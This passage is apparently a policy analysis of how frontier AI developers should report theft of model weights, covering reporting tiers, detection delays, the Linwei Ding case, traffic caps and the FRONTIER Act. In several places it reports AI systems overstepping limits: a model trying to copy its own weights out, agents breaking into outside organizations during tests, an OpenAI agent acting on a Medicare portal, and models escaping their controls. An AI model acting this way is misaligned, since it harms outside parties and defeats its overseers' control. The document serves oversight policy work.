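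Engineers sometimes copy work to a home computer to finish it over a weekend. If company policy forbids this for weights, the copy is unauthorized and the FRONTIER Act probably covers it. Without such a policy, the company could say the engineer was authorized, so companies with the weakest rules would have the least to report. A law can prevent this by requiring a report whenever weights are on a device the developer does not manage, even if company policy permits it. Most of these incidents would be harmless, and the developer could withdraw the report after examining and wiping the device, as nuclear sites can withdraw a false alarm.

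Both federal bills require only developers to report, so a cloud company or outside evaluator that discovers an intruder would have no duty under either. The developer's reporting deadline may not start until that company tells it what happened. Developers also depend on their partners' security. Guru told the hearing that an external evaluator had left a test environment connected to the internet, and that Anthropic found the resulting intrusions only when it reviewed about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure. A law should require every company that holds frontier weights to report a suspected theft promptly to the developer, much as the Pentagon's clause extends to cloud providers.

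A developer should report the theft of an older model because the intruder may have reached newer models through the same system. The theft itself may add little danger if anyone can legally download an equally capable model. Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory testified that open-weight models are rapidly catching up with closed ones, according to the CalMatters transcript. The report can be less urgent if the developer can show that the newer weights were stored elsewhere.

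Finally, a model might try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to exfiltrate weights or help transfer them "outside of a testing environment". That phrase could describe where the weights are going or where the behaviour takes place. On the second reading, the Act would not cover a model that tried to copy itself out of a test, even if it had a real route to the internet. Congress should make clear that the phrase describes where the weights are going. Developers run tests in which a model can try to steal dummy weights, and officials do not need a separate notice each time one does, but they need to know about any attempt that involved real weights or a real network.

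### A tiered trigger

These cases differ too much for a single trigger to suit them all. The three tiers proposed in the table combine the event, the developer's certainty and the model's capability.

| Tier | Event and certainty | Models | What the developer files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Reasonable belief that a person or the model itself has copied any of the weights; unauthorized access if the developer cannot rule out copying | Models with dangerous capabilities, and models nobody has tested | A very short notice, then supplemental reports |
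| Standard | The same events | All other covered models | A short notice with more time to prepare it |
| Standard | An attempt that only the last barrier stopped; weights on an unmanaged device; a model that escapes its controls or tries to move its real weights | All covered models | A short notice with more time to prepare it |
| Summary | Suspicions that the developer has investigated and dismissed; attempts stopped earlier; misbehaviour in a test designed to provoke it | All covered models | Numbers and methods of attack, every three months |

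The 52 reports in the illustration would fall into the urgent and standard tiers, and the other 948 events would appear only as entries in the summaries. Near misses would add some reports to the standard tier. The Hugging Face breach would also belong in the standard tier, because the models escaped their controls but did not take weights.

Developers would object most to the urgent tier, since they would have to report thefts that might not have happened. A company with incomplete logs might have to file an urgent notice about an intruder who copied nothing. Safety advocates would object that the tier could miss dangerous models, because it depends on capability tests that developers largely run themselves, and a company could keep a model out of the tier by running weak tests. Treating untested models as dangerous helps only if the regulator can also reject weak tests.

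The Frontier Model Forum would probably object to including near misses in the standard tier, because it prefers voluntary sharing for them. Its argument is good for minor anomalies, so those belong in the summaries. But an attack that only the last barrier stopped belongs in the standard tier, because the same attacker may try another developer and succeed. California's emergency office might also object that including escaped models would extend reporting to cybersecurity incidents the state never meant to cover. If Congress or a state wanted a law only about weights, it could drop escaped models from the tier.

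Developers would dislike having to count hundreds of failed attacks for the summary tier, and might worry that a leaked summary would make them look insecure. Some officials would want to see individual cases sooner, since an attack that looks minor at one company may be part of a campaign against all five. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate reports, which would ease the developers' concerns but could worsen the officials'. Summaries should therefore include the dates and methods of the attacks even if they leave out the company's name, so that officials can match failed attempts at different developers.

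## How long it takes to notice a theft and report it

Whatever event triggers a report, the time between the start of a theft and the report to the government has four parts:

total delay = copying + detection + decision + report

Copying lasts from when the first byte leaves the developer's systems until the last one does. Detection time runs from the end of copying until staff notice a problem. If they notice during the copying, detection time is zero and they may prevent part of the model from being stolen. After staff notice a problem, engineers and lawyers decide whether they must report the event, and someone files the report.

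A legal deadline limits only the time after its clock starts, so it can make a company decide and report faster, but it does not slow the copying or make the company notice an intruder sooner.

### Copying a trillion parameters

The copying time depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection:

copying time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

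A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The file is twice as large if each parameter takes two bytes, and half as large if each is compressed to half a byte.

| Speed available to the thief | Half a byte each (0.5 terabytes) | One byte each (1 terabyte) | Two bytes each (2 terabytes) |
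|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 11 hours | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 93 days | 185 days |

At the fastest transfer speed, a thief may finish copying the weights before anyone on the security team reads the first alert. At the slowest, the thief would have copied only about 15 percent of a one-terabyte file after two weeks, so staff who notice then can still cut the connection before the copy is complete.

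### Limits on outbound traffic

Developers can push thieves towards the bottom of this table by capping how fast data can leave the systems where they keep the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the caps the company had in place when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The weights are very large, so a low cap slows a thief far more than it slows someone sending a document. Unusually heavy traffic can also alert the security team, which can then block it. Anthropic found that setting the caps forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

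The cap has to leave room for legitimate traffic, and the thief can use whatever is left over:

room for the thief = cap − normal traffic

Suppose a system that serves customers sends out one terabyte of answers a day, and the developer caps its outgoing traffic at 1.2 terabytes a day. A thief could use the spare 0.2 terabytes to steal a one-terabyte model in five days. If the developer lowered the cap to 1.02 terabytes, the theft would take 50 days. A thief who tried to go faster would crowd out answers to customers, who would complain. Research systems that serve no customers could have much lower caps.

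Anthropic called its 2025 controls "preliminary" and expected to tighten them until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult. It did not publish the caps, so outsiders cannot work out from the announcement how long a theft would take today. It also said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

Traffic caps do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Anthropic also requires any employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary approval from a second person. Those approvals give investigators a short list of people and times to check.

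### How long intruders stay hidden

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google that investigates break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who seek long-term access to companies' systems. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy back door, went undetected for 393 days on average.

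The espionage figure is the most relevant to weight theft because a spy has strong reasons to avoid detection, while many criminals want their victims to know about them. Mandiant found that in 44 percent of ransomware cases the attackers themselves told the victim, which ends the dwell time regardless of how good the victim's security is.

Even a strict traffic cap might not stop a patient spy from finishing a theft before anyone notices. Stealing one terabyte would take longer than the 122-day dwell time only if the thief's share of the connection stayed below about 0.76 megabits per second. This comparison is a little pessimistic, because dwell time starts when the intruder gets in, and the intruder then needs time to find and reach the weights.

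Mandiant's figures probably understate how long intruders stay, because they cover only cases that Mandiant investigated and leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Suppose investigators find seven intrusions, which lasted 2, 5, 9, 14, 40, 100 and 200 days. The median is 14 days. If four more intruders have been inside other networks for over 200 days without being found, the median for all eleven is 100 days. The rise in Mandiant's median from 11 to 14 days might be partly good news, if it means that companies found more of their long-hidden intruders. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases.

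Evidence is also lost when an intruder goes unnoticed for a long time. Many companies keep logs for 90 days. If such a company discovers an intruder on day 122, it has already lost the records of the first 32 days and may be unable to tell whether the intruder copied the weights then. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that the BRICKSTORM malware leaves investigators few traces because it runs on network equipment with little storage and no standard security software. A reporting law would therefore work better if it also required developers to keep at least two years of access and traffic logs for the systems that hold their weights.

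Companies first detected the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases. An outside organization told them in 34 percent, and the attacker did in the remaining 14 percent. A reporting duty could speed up detection by adding to such outside warnings, because a report from one developer can prompt another to look for the same intruder.

### Linwei Ding's 587 days

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets by an insider, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took confidential files about the chips and software that the company uses to train and run AI models, but not model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded files to a personal cloud account periodically from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

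Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied text from the source files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He took more than 1,000 files this way and founded a company in China while still working for Google.

On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files from China to a second account. This time Google noticed, and by 8 December an investigator had questioned him. Ding replied that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the stolen material to his personal computer, according to the Justice Department's account in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

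Google found the earlier uploads on about 29 December, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup. It cut off his access and searched his network history. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

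The copying took 346 days and the detection another 241, or 587 in total. The decision and the report together took no more than eight days, since the FBI was searching Ding's home by then. If Google called the FBI only on the day of the search, a 72-hour deadline starting on 29 December would have made the call five days earlier. Weights would be much harder to steal through PDFs because the files are much larger, but the case shows how little time a deadline can save when a company takes 19 months to discover a theft.

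The courts took longer still. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) followed on 5 March 2024, and a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the trade-secret thefts. The Justice Department is appealing the August ruling, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

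### When the clock starts

Two laws with the same 72-hour deadline can require reports months apart if the 72 hours start at different moments. The table applies three possible starting points to Ding's thefts, as if the files had been model weights and Google had been required to report their theft. The 60-day review in the last row is hypothetical.

| What starts the 72 hours | Date in Ding's case | Report due | Days after the first upload |
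|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of any unauthorized transfer | 8 December 2023 | 11 December 2023 | 569 |
| Reasonable belief that he had taken the main set of files | 29 December 2023 | 1 January 2024 | 590 |
| A formal finding of theft, after a 60-day internal review | 27 February 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 650 |

Of the triggers in the table, discovery leads to the earliest report, but only if the law defines "discovery". Some defence contractors treat an incident as discovered only once an internal review has confirmed it, which would make the report in the first row as late as the one in the third.

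Reasonable belief is harder to postpone, but it still leaves a gap. In Ding's case, Google's records contained evidence of the 2022 uploads, but nobody had looked at it, so Google could fairly have argued that it had not yet learned the relevant facts. A law could close this gap by requiring a developer that confirms one unauthorized transfer to search that account's full history within a week. Google's search seems to have been quick once it had a reason to make one. If it had searched on 8 December, it might have found the main theft before Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

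A formal determination is the weakest starting point because the company controls when it makes one, and its lawyers may want to see every test result first. In the table, the report would be due only four days before the actual indictment. The SEC uses this starting point for disclosure to investors and tries to limit the problem by forbidding "unreasonable delay", but a regulator would have to prove afterwards that a review had taken too long.

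The best rule would start the reporting clock when a developer reasonably believes its weights were stolen, or 14 days after it finds suspicious access to them that it still cannot explain. Developers would still have to report some innocent events, but 14 days is long enough to check whether an engineer was travelling, and a developer that still cannot explain the access has a problem worth reporting. A careless company could avoid the duty by not looking at its alerts, so the regulator would need the power to inspect those alerts.

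### Two delays at AI companies in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly AI developers notice and report problems. In both, the intruder was the company's own AI, and neither incident was a theft of weights.

In June, an OpenAI agent was active on a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. A 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI learned of the incident would have brought the report forward by 7 to 37 days. That is much more than in Ding's case, and it is the best evidence here that a deadline can make reporting much faster once a company knows about a problem.

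At Anthropic, detection took longer than disclosure. The company disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organizations during tests that went back to April. It found the breaches in a log review that it began after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which Arnold and Llerena date to 21 July, so the earliest breach had gone unnoticed for at least 82 days. Anthropic went public within ten days of starting the review, so a legal deadline could have brought disclosure forward by a week at most.

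Anthropic's review also shows how one company's disclosure can help another notice its own problem. OpenAI made its announcement voluntarily and publicly, so Anthropic heard about it at once. A confidential report to a regulator would have the same effect only if the regulator warned other companies.

Two incidents are too few to estimate a typical delay, and rogue test agents may be easier or harder to spot than human spies. If an agent breaks into another company, that company's security team may notice, as happened at Hugging Face, but a thief who quietly copies weights gives outsiders no reason to contact the developer.

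### A short notice, then the details

The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause or measured the full impact. It warns that such deadlines will lead to "premature and unreliable reports" or place unrealistic burdens on companies. Writing reports can also take engineers away from stopping the intrusion, and an early report can mislead officials. If Google had reported Ding's December upload on 11 December, the report would have described a few files and an employee with an innocent explanation.

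Even a long investigation may not settle the facts. Prosecutors alleged in March 2024 that Ding had taken more than 500 files, and eleven months later they raised the figure to more than 1,000. If the law had required a report only once there was a complete and reliable account, the report would have come well over a year after Google found the theft.

Arnold and Llerena suggest a better solution. Where a quick report would interfere with the response, the law could require only a simple notice at first, then a thorough report once the company has resolved the incident or officials ask for one. This answers most of the Forum's objection, which concerns deadlines for finished analysis. But it is hard to tell when a weight theft is resolved, so the later reports need fixed deadlines.

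For the theft of weights, a staged duty could work like this:

- Within 72 hours, or 24 for the most dangerous models, the developer gives the name of the model, when staff noticed the problem, whether data may still be leaving, and a person to call. It labels anything uncertain as uncertain.
- Within 14 days, it reports how the intruder got in, the earliest known access, how much data left and how far back its logs go. If it does not know, it says so and explains what it is doing to find out.
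- Within 60 days, it gives the root cause and the dates on which the copying, detection, decision and first report each began and ended. It must send a correction whenever it learns that something important in an earlier report was wrong.

The first notice doesn't require an investigation, so a lawyer or duty manager could submit it while the engineers kept working.

Arnold and Llerena also want to know how long OpenAI took to detect the Hugging Face breach and then stop it. If every final report gave these times, a regulator could see which delays were common. If most developers took months to notice an intruder and two days to report it, a shorter reporting deadline would achieve little, and requiring better monitoring would be more useful.

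## What a regulator can do once told, and how fast

By the time an official hears about a weight theft, the thief may have had a complete copy for months. The official can still act, but most useful steps require powers held by others, such as the FBI, a cloud company or the developer. The table lists six responses, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are estimates, based where possible on the precedents described below.

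| Response | Who can do it | What they need from the report | Likely time | Does it work once a copy is abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a transfer and preserve evidence | The developer and its providers; federal agencies can make US providers keep records | Destination addresses, accounts, times | Minutes to hours | Too late to stop the copying; other countries may preserve evidence |
| Warn other developers and cloud hosts | The office that takes the report, CISA, or the developer | How the intruder got in, and with what tools | Hours to days | Yes, for models that nobody has stolen yet |
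| Search premises and seize servers | The FBI, with a judge's warrant | A place to search and evidence linking it to the theft | Days in the US, much longer elsewhere | Only if the other country helps |
| Search hosting services for the files | The hosting companies | File fingerprints | Days, then again whenever copies reappear | On sites that cooperate |
| Prepare defences | CISA, health agencies, software companies, likely targets | What the model can do without its safeguards | Weeks to months | Yes |
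| Impose sanctions, export restrictions or charges | The Treasury, Commerce and Justice departments | The thief's identity, backers and motive | Months to years | They can hurt the thief but don't remove the copy |

### Stopping the copying and keeping the evidence

Only the developer and its providers can cut a connection within minutes, and they should do so before they write to anyone. An official can be more help with the server that receives the files. A thief may send stolen files to a rented server and collect them later. If that server is in the United States, the company that owns it can suspend the account, which could contain the theft if the thief has not yet moved the files elsewhere. A report within the hour would then be far more useful than one within three days.

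Records of a rented server can disappear soon after the thief stops using it. US law lets federal agencies require a communications or cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while investigators apply for a court order. The agency needs the server's address, the account and the times of the transfers, which a developer with good traffic logs can supply on the first day. For servers abroad, members of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that China and Russia have not joined, keep contacts on call around the clock to handle such requests.

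### Warning the next target

An intruder who got into one developer through a flaw in widely used software can probably get into another. A warning can describe the flaw and the attacker's servers without naming the victim, so that other companies can check their own logs. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, and disclosed them within ten days of starting to look.

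Members of the Frontier Model Forum can already warn each other under an agreement that covers the technical traces an attacker leaves. They may use the information only for safety and security. Developers outside the Forum have no such channel, and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. An official with an up-to-date contact list could reach every developer on the same day.

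A warning could also reach the intruder, who may then erase traces or rush to finish copying, so investigators sometimes want to keep quiet for a while. Silence was the default when intruders broke into TRANSCOM's contractors. A better rule would require the office to warn other developers within a day unless the FBI gives a written reason to wait.

Cloud companies are harder to enlist, because a stolen model can run on too little hardware to stand out. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Thousands of ordinary customers rent servers like this. A cloud company could act on a suspect's name, payment details or network address, but it could not identify the thief by the size of the order.

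### Warrants and seizures

The two federal reporting bills would send reports to Commerce officials, who could not search a house. The FBI can, once a judge agrees that a particular place probably contains evidence of a crime. In Linwei Ding's case, agents searched his home eight days after Google found his earlier uploads. That was fast, but the case was easy because Google gave the agents an employee's name, a US address and a full record of his uploads. An anonymous intruder working through a chain of rented servers would take far longer to find.

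The most useful information in a developer's report is whatever links the theft to a person or a machine. A seized server may show whether the thief sent the files elsewhere, which helps officials decide whether to keep looking. If the server is abroad, the FBI has to ask that country's government to seize it, and that government may refuse, especially if its own intelligence service ordered the theft.

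### Looking for the stolen file

Hosting services can search for a stolen weight file if they have its hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the whole file. Identical files always have the same hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, so the developer can share it safely. A hosting service can then compute the hash of each large upload and compare it with the one the developer shared.

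The method is easy to defeat. If the thief changes a single weight, the new file has a completely different hash, and a thief who retrains or compresses the model changes nearly all of them. Comparing the weights themselves is more robust. If *a* and *b* are the lists of weights from the same layer of two models, then

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. Identical weights give 1. Two models that different companies trained separately usually give something near 0, while a lightly retrained copy stays close to 1. A clever thief can shuffle the order of the model's internal units without changing its behaviour, which spoils the comparison until an examiner undoes the shuffling. Somebody also has to hold both sets of weights to make the comparison, so in practice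 the developer would do it after a hosting service flagged a suspicious file.

The spread of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 shows the limits of searching. Meta announced the models on 24 February and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a BitTorrent download. BitTorrent users fetch pieces of a file from each other's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted or linked to the files, but people kept sharing them. Within two weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

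Meta knew exactly which files had leaked and could see people sharing them in public. A hosting service could not find weights that a spy kept on a private machine. But Meta had little reason to fight hard, since few people thought LLaMA was very dangerous and the company released its successor for anyone to download that July. Governments and platforms might do better against a model that could help someone build a weapon. They would also need a firmer legal basis than copyright takedown requests, because it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights.

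### Preparing for what the model can do

Preparing defences works wherever the stolen copy is, because it means changing the targets rather than acting against the thief. It depends almost entirely on knowing what the model is good at. If the model can find flaws in software, for example, software companies should look for those flaws before the thief does. They have an unusual advantage, because the developer still has the original model and can let them use it.

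Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that in June 2026, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 was under an export restriction, US officials let the company provide it to about 100 US organizations that run and protect critical infrastructure. After a theft, the same organizations could use the original model to test their systems against attacks made with the stolen copy. They would still need weeks to install the fixes, and a hospital with old equipment might need much longer.

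If the model's main danger is biological, companies that make DNA to order could screen requests more strictly, and health agencies could check their stocks of tests and treatments. These steps are slower and less certain because officials would not know which pathogen to prepare for.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, collects precedents for emergency government action. US aviation officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. The evacuation of the town nearest Chernobyl began 36 hours into the accident. Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Singapore began quarantining people within a month of its first case and contained the disease within 11 weeks.

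These actions kept people away from the danger, as defensive work after a weight theft would, but did not reverse the original accident. The aviation agency acted so fast because it already directed the country's air traffic. No agency controls the computers of every bank, hospital and power company, so preparing for a stolen model will probably take closer to Singapore's weeks than to the single hour in 2001.

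### Sanctions and charges

Legal punishment usually comes last because it needs the most proof. Prosecutors charged Ding 67 days after Google found the earlier uploads, and the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese firms tied to him more than two years after the discovery. Prosecutors may also need to prove whom a thief meant to benefit, as the collapse of Ding's espionage convictions showed. A developer's report can help them do so if it preserves messages, payment records and other evidence of who the thief was working for.

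Sanctions can make it harder for a company to buy chips or sell a product that it built on stolen weights. They would have much less effect on an intelligence agency that uses the stolen model in secret and has nothing to sell.

### What a useful report contains

The six responses point to a fairly short list of facts:

- the exact model and version, including whether the developer has released it
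- fingerprints of the stolen files
- how much left the system, in what format, and whether the thief also took the software that runs the model
- the addresses, accounts and malicious programs that the attacker used, and the flaw that let the attacker in
- what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, particularly in hacking and biology

The FRONTIER Act requires none of these facts. The company in the imagined theft of February 2027 could satisfy the Act's short list by reporting that someone copied a frontier model's weights without permission on 30 January, and that the incident was unrelated to internal use. Nobody could use that report to warn another developer, search for the file or protect a hospital.

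An official who received such a report would have to telephone the company. Other parts of the bill would help a little. Developers above the $1 billion spending threshold would have to register three contact people and send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers would also have to publish a report on each frontier model when they release it. Officials might therefore already know something about a stolen model, but a summary of risks is a poor substitute for test results on a version without safeguards.

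The fingerprints and test results exist before any theft, so a developer could file them in advance for each important version of a model. Its first notice after a theft would then need only the version's name for officials to retrieve them. This would partly answer the objection developers will raise, that they cannot compile all this information in 72 hours, though they would still have a point about the attacker's methods. However, the government would hold a collection of dangerous test results that spies would like to read. Officials could reduce that risk by keeping only the fingerprints and leaving the full results with the developer in a sealed file, ready to send.

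### The directive of June 2026

Governments can act quickly on a model when its owner obeys. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those it employed. To ensure it complied, Anthropic turned both models off for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept running.

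The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards limited the model's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. The National Law Review describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

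The Commerce Department did not need a reporting law to act. Engadget cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned it about the models. Officials stopped the models within hours but took much longer to decide whether they had to stay off. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his staff had spent the previous two weeks analysing Fable 5 with Anthropic.

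The order worked because everyone reached the models through Anthropic's servers. If a thief had held a copy of Mythos 5 that weekend, the order would have cut off Anthropic's customers, including the organizations using the model for defence, but would not have stopped the thief from using it.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) would create a special procedure for such orders. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if any of these presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

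The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. After receiving the order, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. If both take the full time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time after finding again that the risk exists. Anyone who breaks an order could pay $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

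These orders would not cover a thief's copy, because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act together with them. The section also covers models made by retraining or compressing the original, as a thief might do, but its orders still bind only the same people. A rival company that stole the weights might receive a separate order if it had also trained a large enough model, though a US court could enforce that order only against people and property within its jurisdiction.

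After a theft, Section 8 would be most useful for preventing a second one. The Secretary can make a restriction depend on specified security measures, so an order could stop a company from using its next model until it had moved the weights to an isolated network. The Secretary would first have to find that using the model under the existing security presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which could be hard to show for a model nobody has finished testing. The Secretary could also choose the wrong restriction. Suspending the stolen model entirely would deny defenders access to the original when they most needed it.

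Section 8 would also limit the government's other options. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to repeat the June directive would have to use Section 8 or show that they were acting for a substantially different reason, and a developer could sue if it disagreed. These limits would protect companies from sudden, unexplained orders, but they could also delay action in an urgent case while lawyers argued about which power applied.

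### Who has to act on a report

Critics of the FRONTIER Act complain that the Under Secretary has no duty to escalate most incident reports, and the bill's text confirms this. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer, but does not have to pass it to the Secretary, warn anyone or do anything else within a set time.

The only compulsory route to the Secretary starts with the outside verifiers that the largest developers must hire. If a verifier decides that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours. This applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, perhaps five companies today. The referral depends on the verifier's judgment about the model, so a report of stolen weights would not have to reach the Secretary, even if it came from the biggest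 developer in the country.

A second complaint, also correct, is that the office taking the reports would have no power to demand documents or testimony. For the largest developers, however, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident. The verifier has access to the developer's records, systems and staff, and the Under Secretary can ask for the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. A determined official could learn a great deal about a theft this way, but it would take time, and the investigator would be a firm that the developer pays. The office would have to rely on smaller developers to cooperate voluntarily.

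Other parts of the government could do more. Stealing trade secrets is a crime, so federal prosecutors could use a grand jury to demand evidence. The attorney general could also sue a developer that failed to report. But prosecutors want to convict a thief, and they may keep evidence secret for a year or more while they build a case. An official who has to warn four other developers by the evening needs answers without opening a criminal investigation. The AI Incident Reporting Act would serve that official better, because it would let Commerce demand records and compel witnesses to testify.

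Staffing could matter as much as legal powers. The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary but sets aside no money for the office, and the fees developers pay are meant to cover only registration costs. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that institutions appoint response staff and agree on procedures while the reporting duty is being developed. Congress could write that into the bill by requiring an officer on duty at all hours, as the NRC has at its operations centre, and a practice exercise before the first reports are due.

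### A regime that starts before the incident

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has proposed a fuller system with three phases. In the first, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

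In the second phase, the developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. It can call a phone line staffed around the clock or send a form describing the incident, its effects and the developer's response so far. The agency coordinates the emergency response. In the third phase, the agency investigates the cause, with access to documents and the model, including some access to the model's inner workings. It can then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

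Ortega illustrates this with an attacker who uses a commercial model to write deceptive emails to workers at an electricity grid operator. The developer blocks the attacker and calls the agency six hours after discovering the misuse. The agency warns the grid operator and gives the attacker's network addresses to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins to study how the attacker got past the model's filter, then requires all developers to test their models against similar tricks.

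Part of this response would fail if the attacker had stolen the weights, because the developer could not block anyone from using the stolen copy. The agency could still warn the grid and share the attacker's addresses. It would also be investigating a weakness in the developer's network instead of one in the model's filter.

The proposal's definition of an incident works surprisingly well for weight theft, which Ortega does not discuss. Many arguments for a model's safety rest on safeguards that only the developer can maintain, such as filters and account bans. A theft invalidates such an argument, so the developer would have to report it even if nobody had been hurt. If the developer had shown that the model was too weak to help an attacker, that argument would still hold after a theft, and the theft might not need an urgent report. The national security case would also give officials much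 of the information they would need about the model's capabilities after a theft.

The proposal's main gap is that it covers only models in public use. Thieves may prefer an unreleased model, which might not have a national security case. Ortega notes that developers could write one for internal use, and for weight theft this would be essential. He also admits that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since each claim creates more events to report. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims. That would move the reporting system closer to advance approval, which developers would resist more strongly than a duty to report.

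### Learning from incidents after the Cyber Safety Review Board

The slowest response is to work out why a theft succeeded and change the rules for everyone. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the NRC began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980. In aviation, one agency investigates crashes, with full access to flight and maintenance records, and another turns its findings into rules. Developers could improve their security much faster than that, but only if someone studies the incidents and publishes the lessons.

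The United States had a body that did this for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 and modeled on aviation's crash investigators. Its best-known investigation, published in 2024, concerned Chinese hackers who used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. As with stolen model weights, the original stayed in place, and Microsoft could not tell the board how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The company corrected an inaccurate public explanation of the theft only after repeated questions from the board. An incident form would probably not have produced that correction, because Microsoft would have filled it in with the explanation it then believed.

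The board existed under an executive order, not a statute, and had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025, the department ended it with a memo while the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. Nobody had revived the board by July 2026. Its investigation stopped partway, even though the companies and agencies involved still needed to know how the intruders had got in.

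Neither federal reporting bill would create a similar board for AI. The FRONTIER Act's annual summary to Congress would contain only anonymized totals and general information, which could show that thefts were increasing but probably not why. If Congress wants developers to learn from each other's thefts, it should establish an investigating board by statute, with its own budget and the power to demand records. The board should also be separate from the office that collects penalties, so that engineers can explain their mistakes more freely.

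## Whether a duty to report deters theft or encourages concealment

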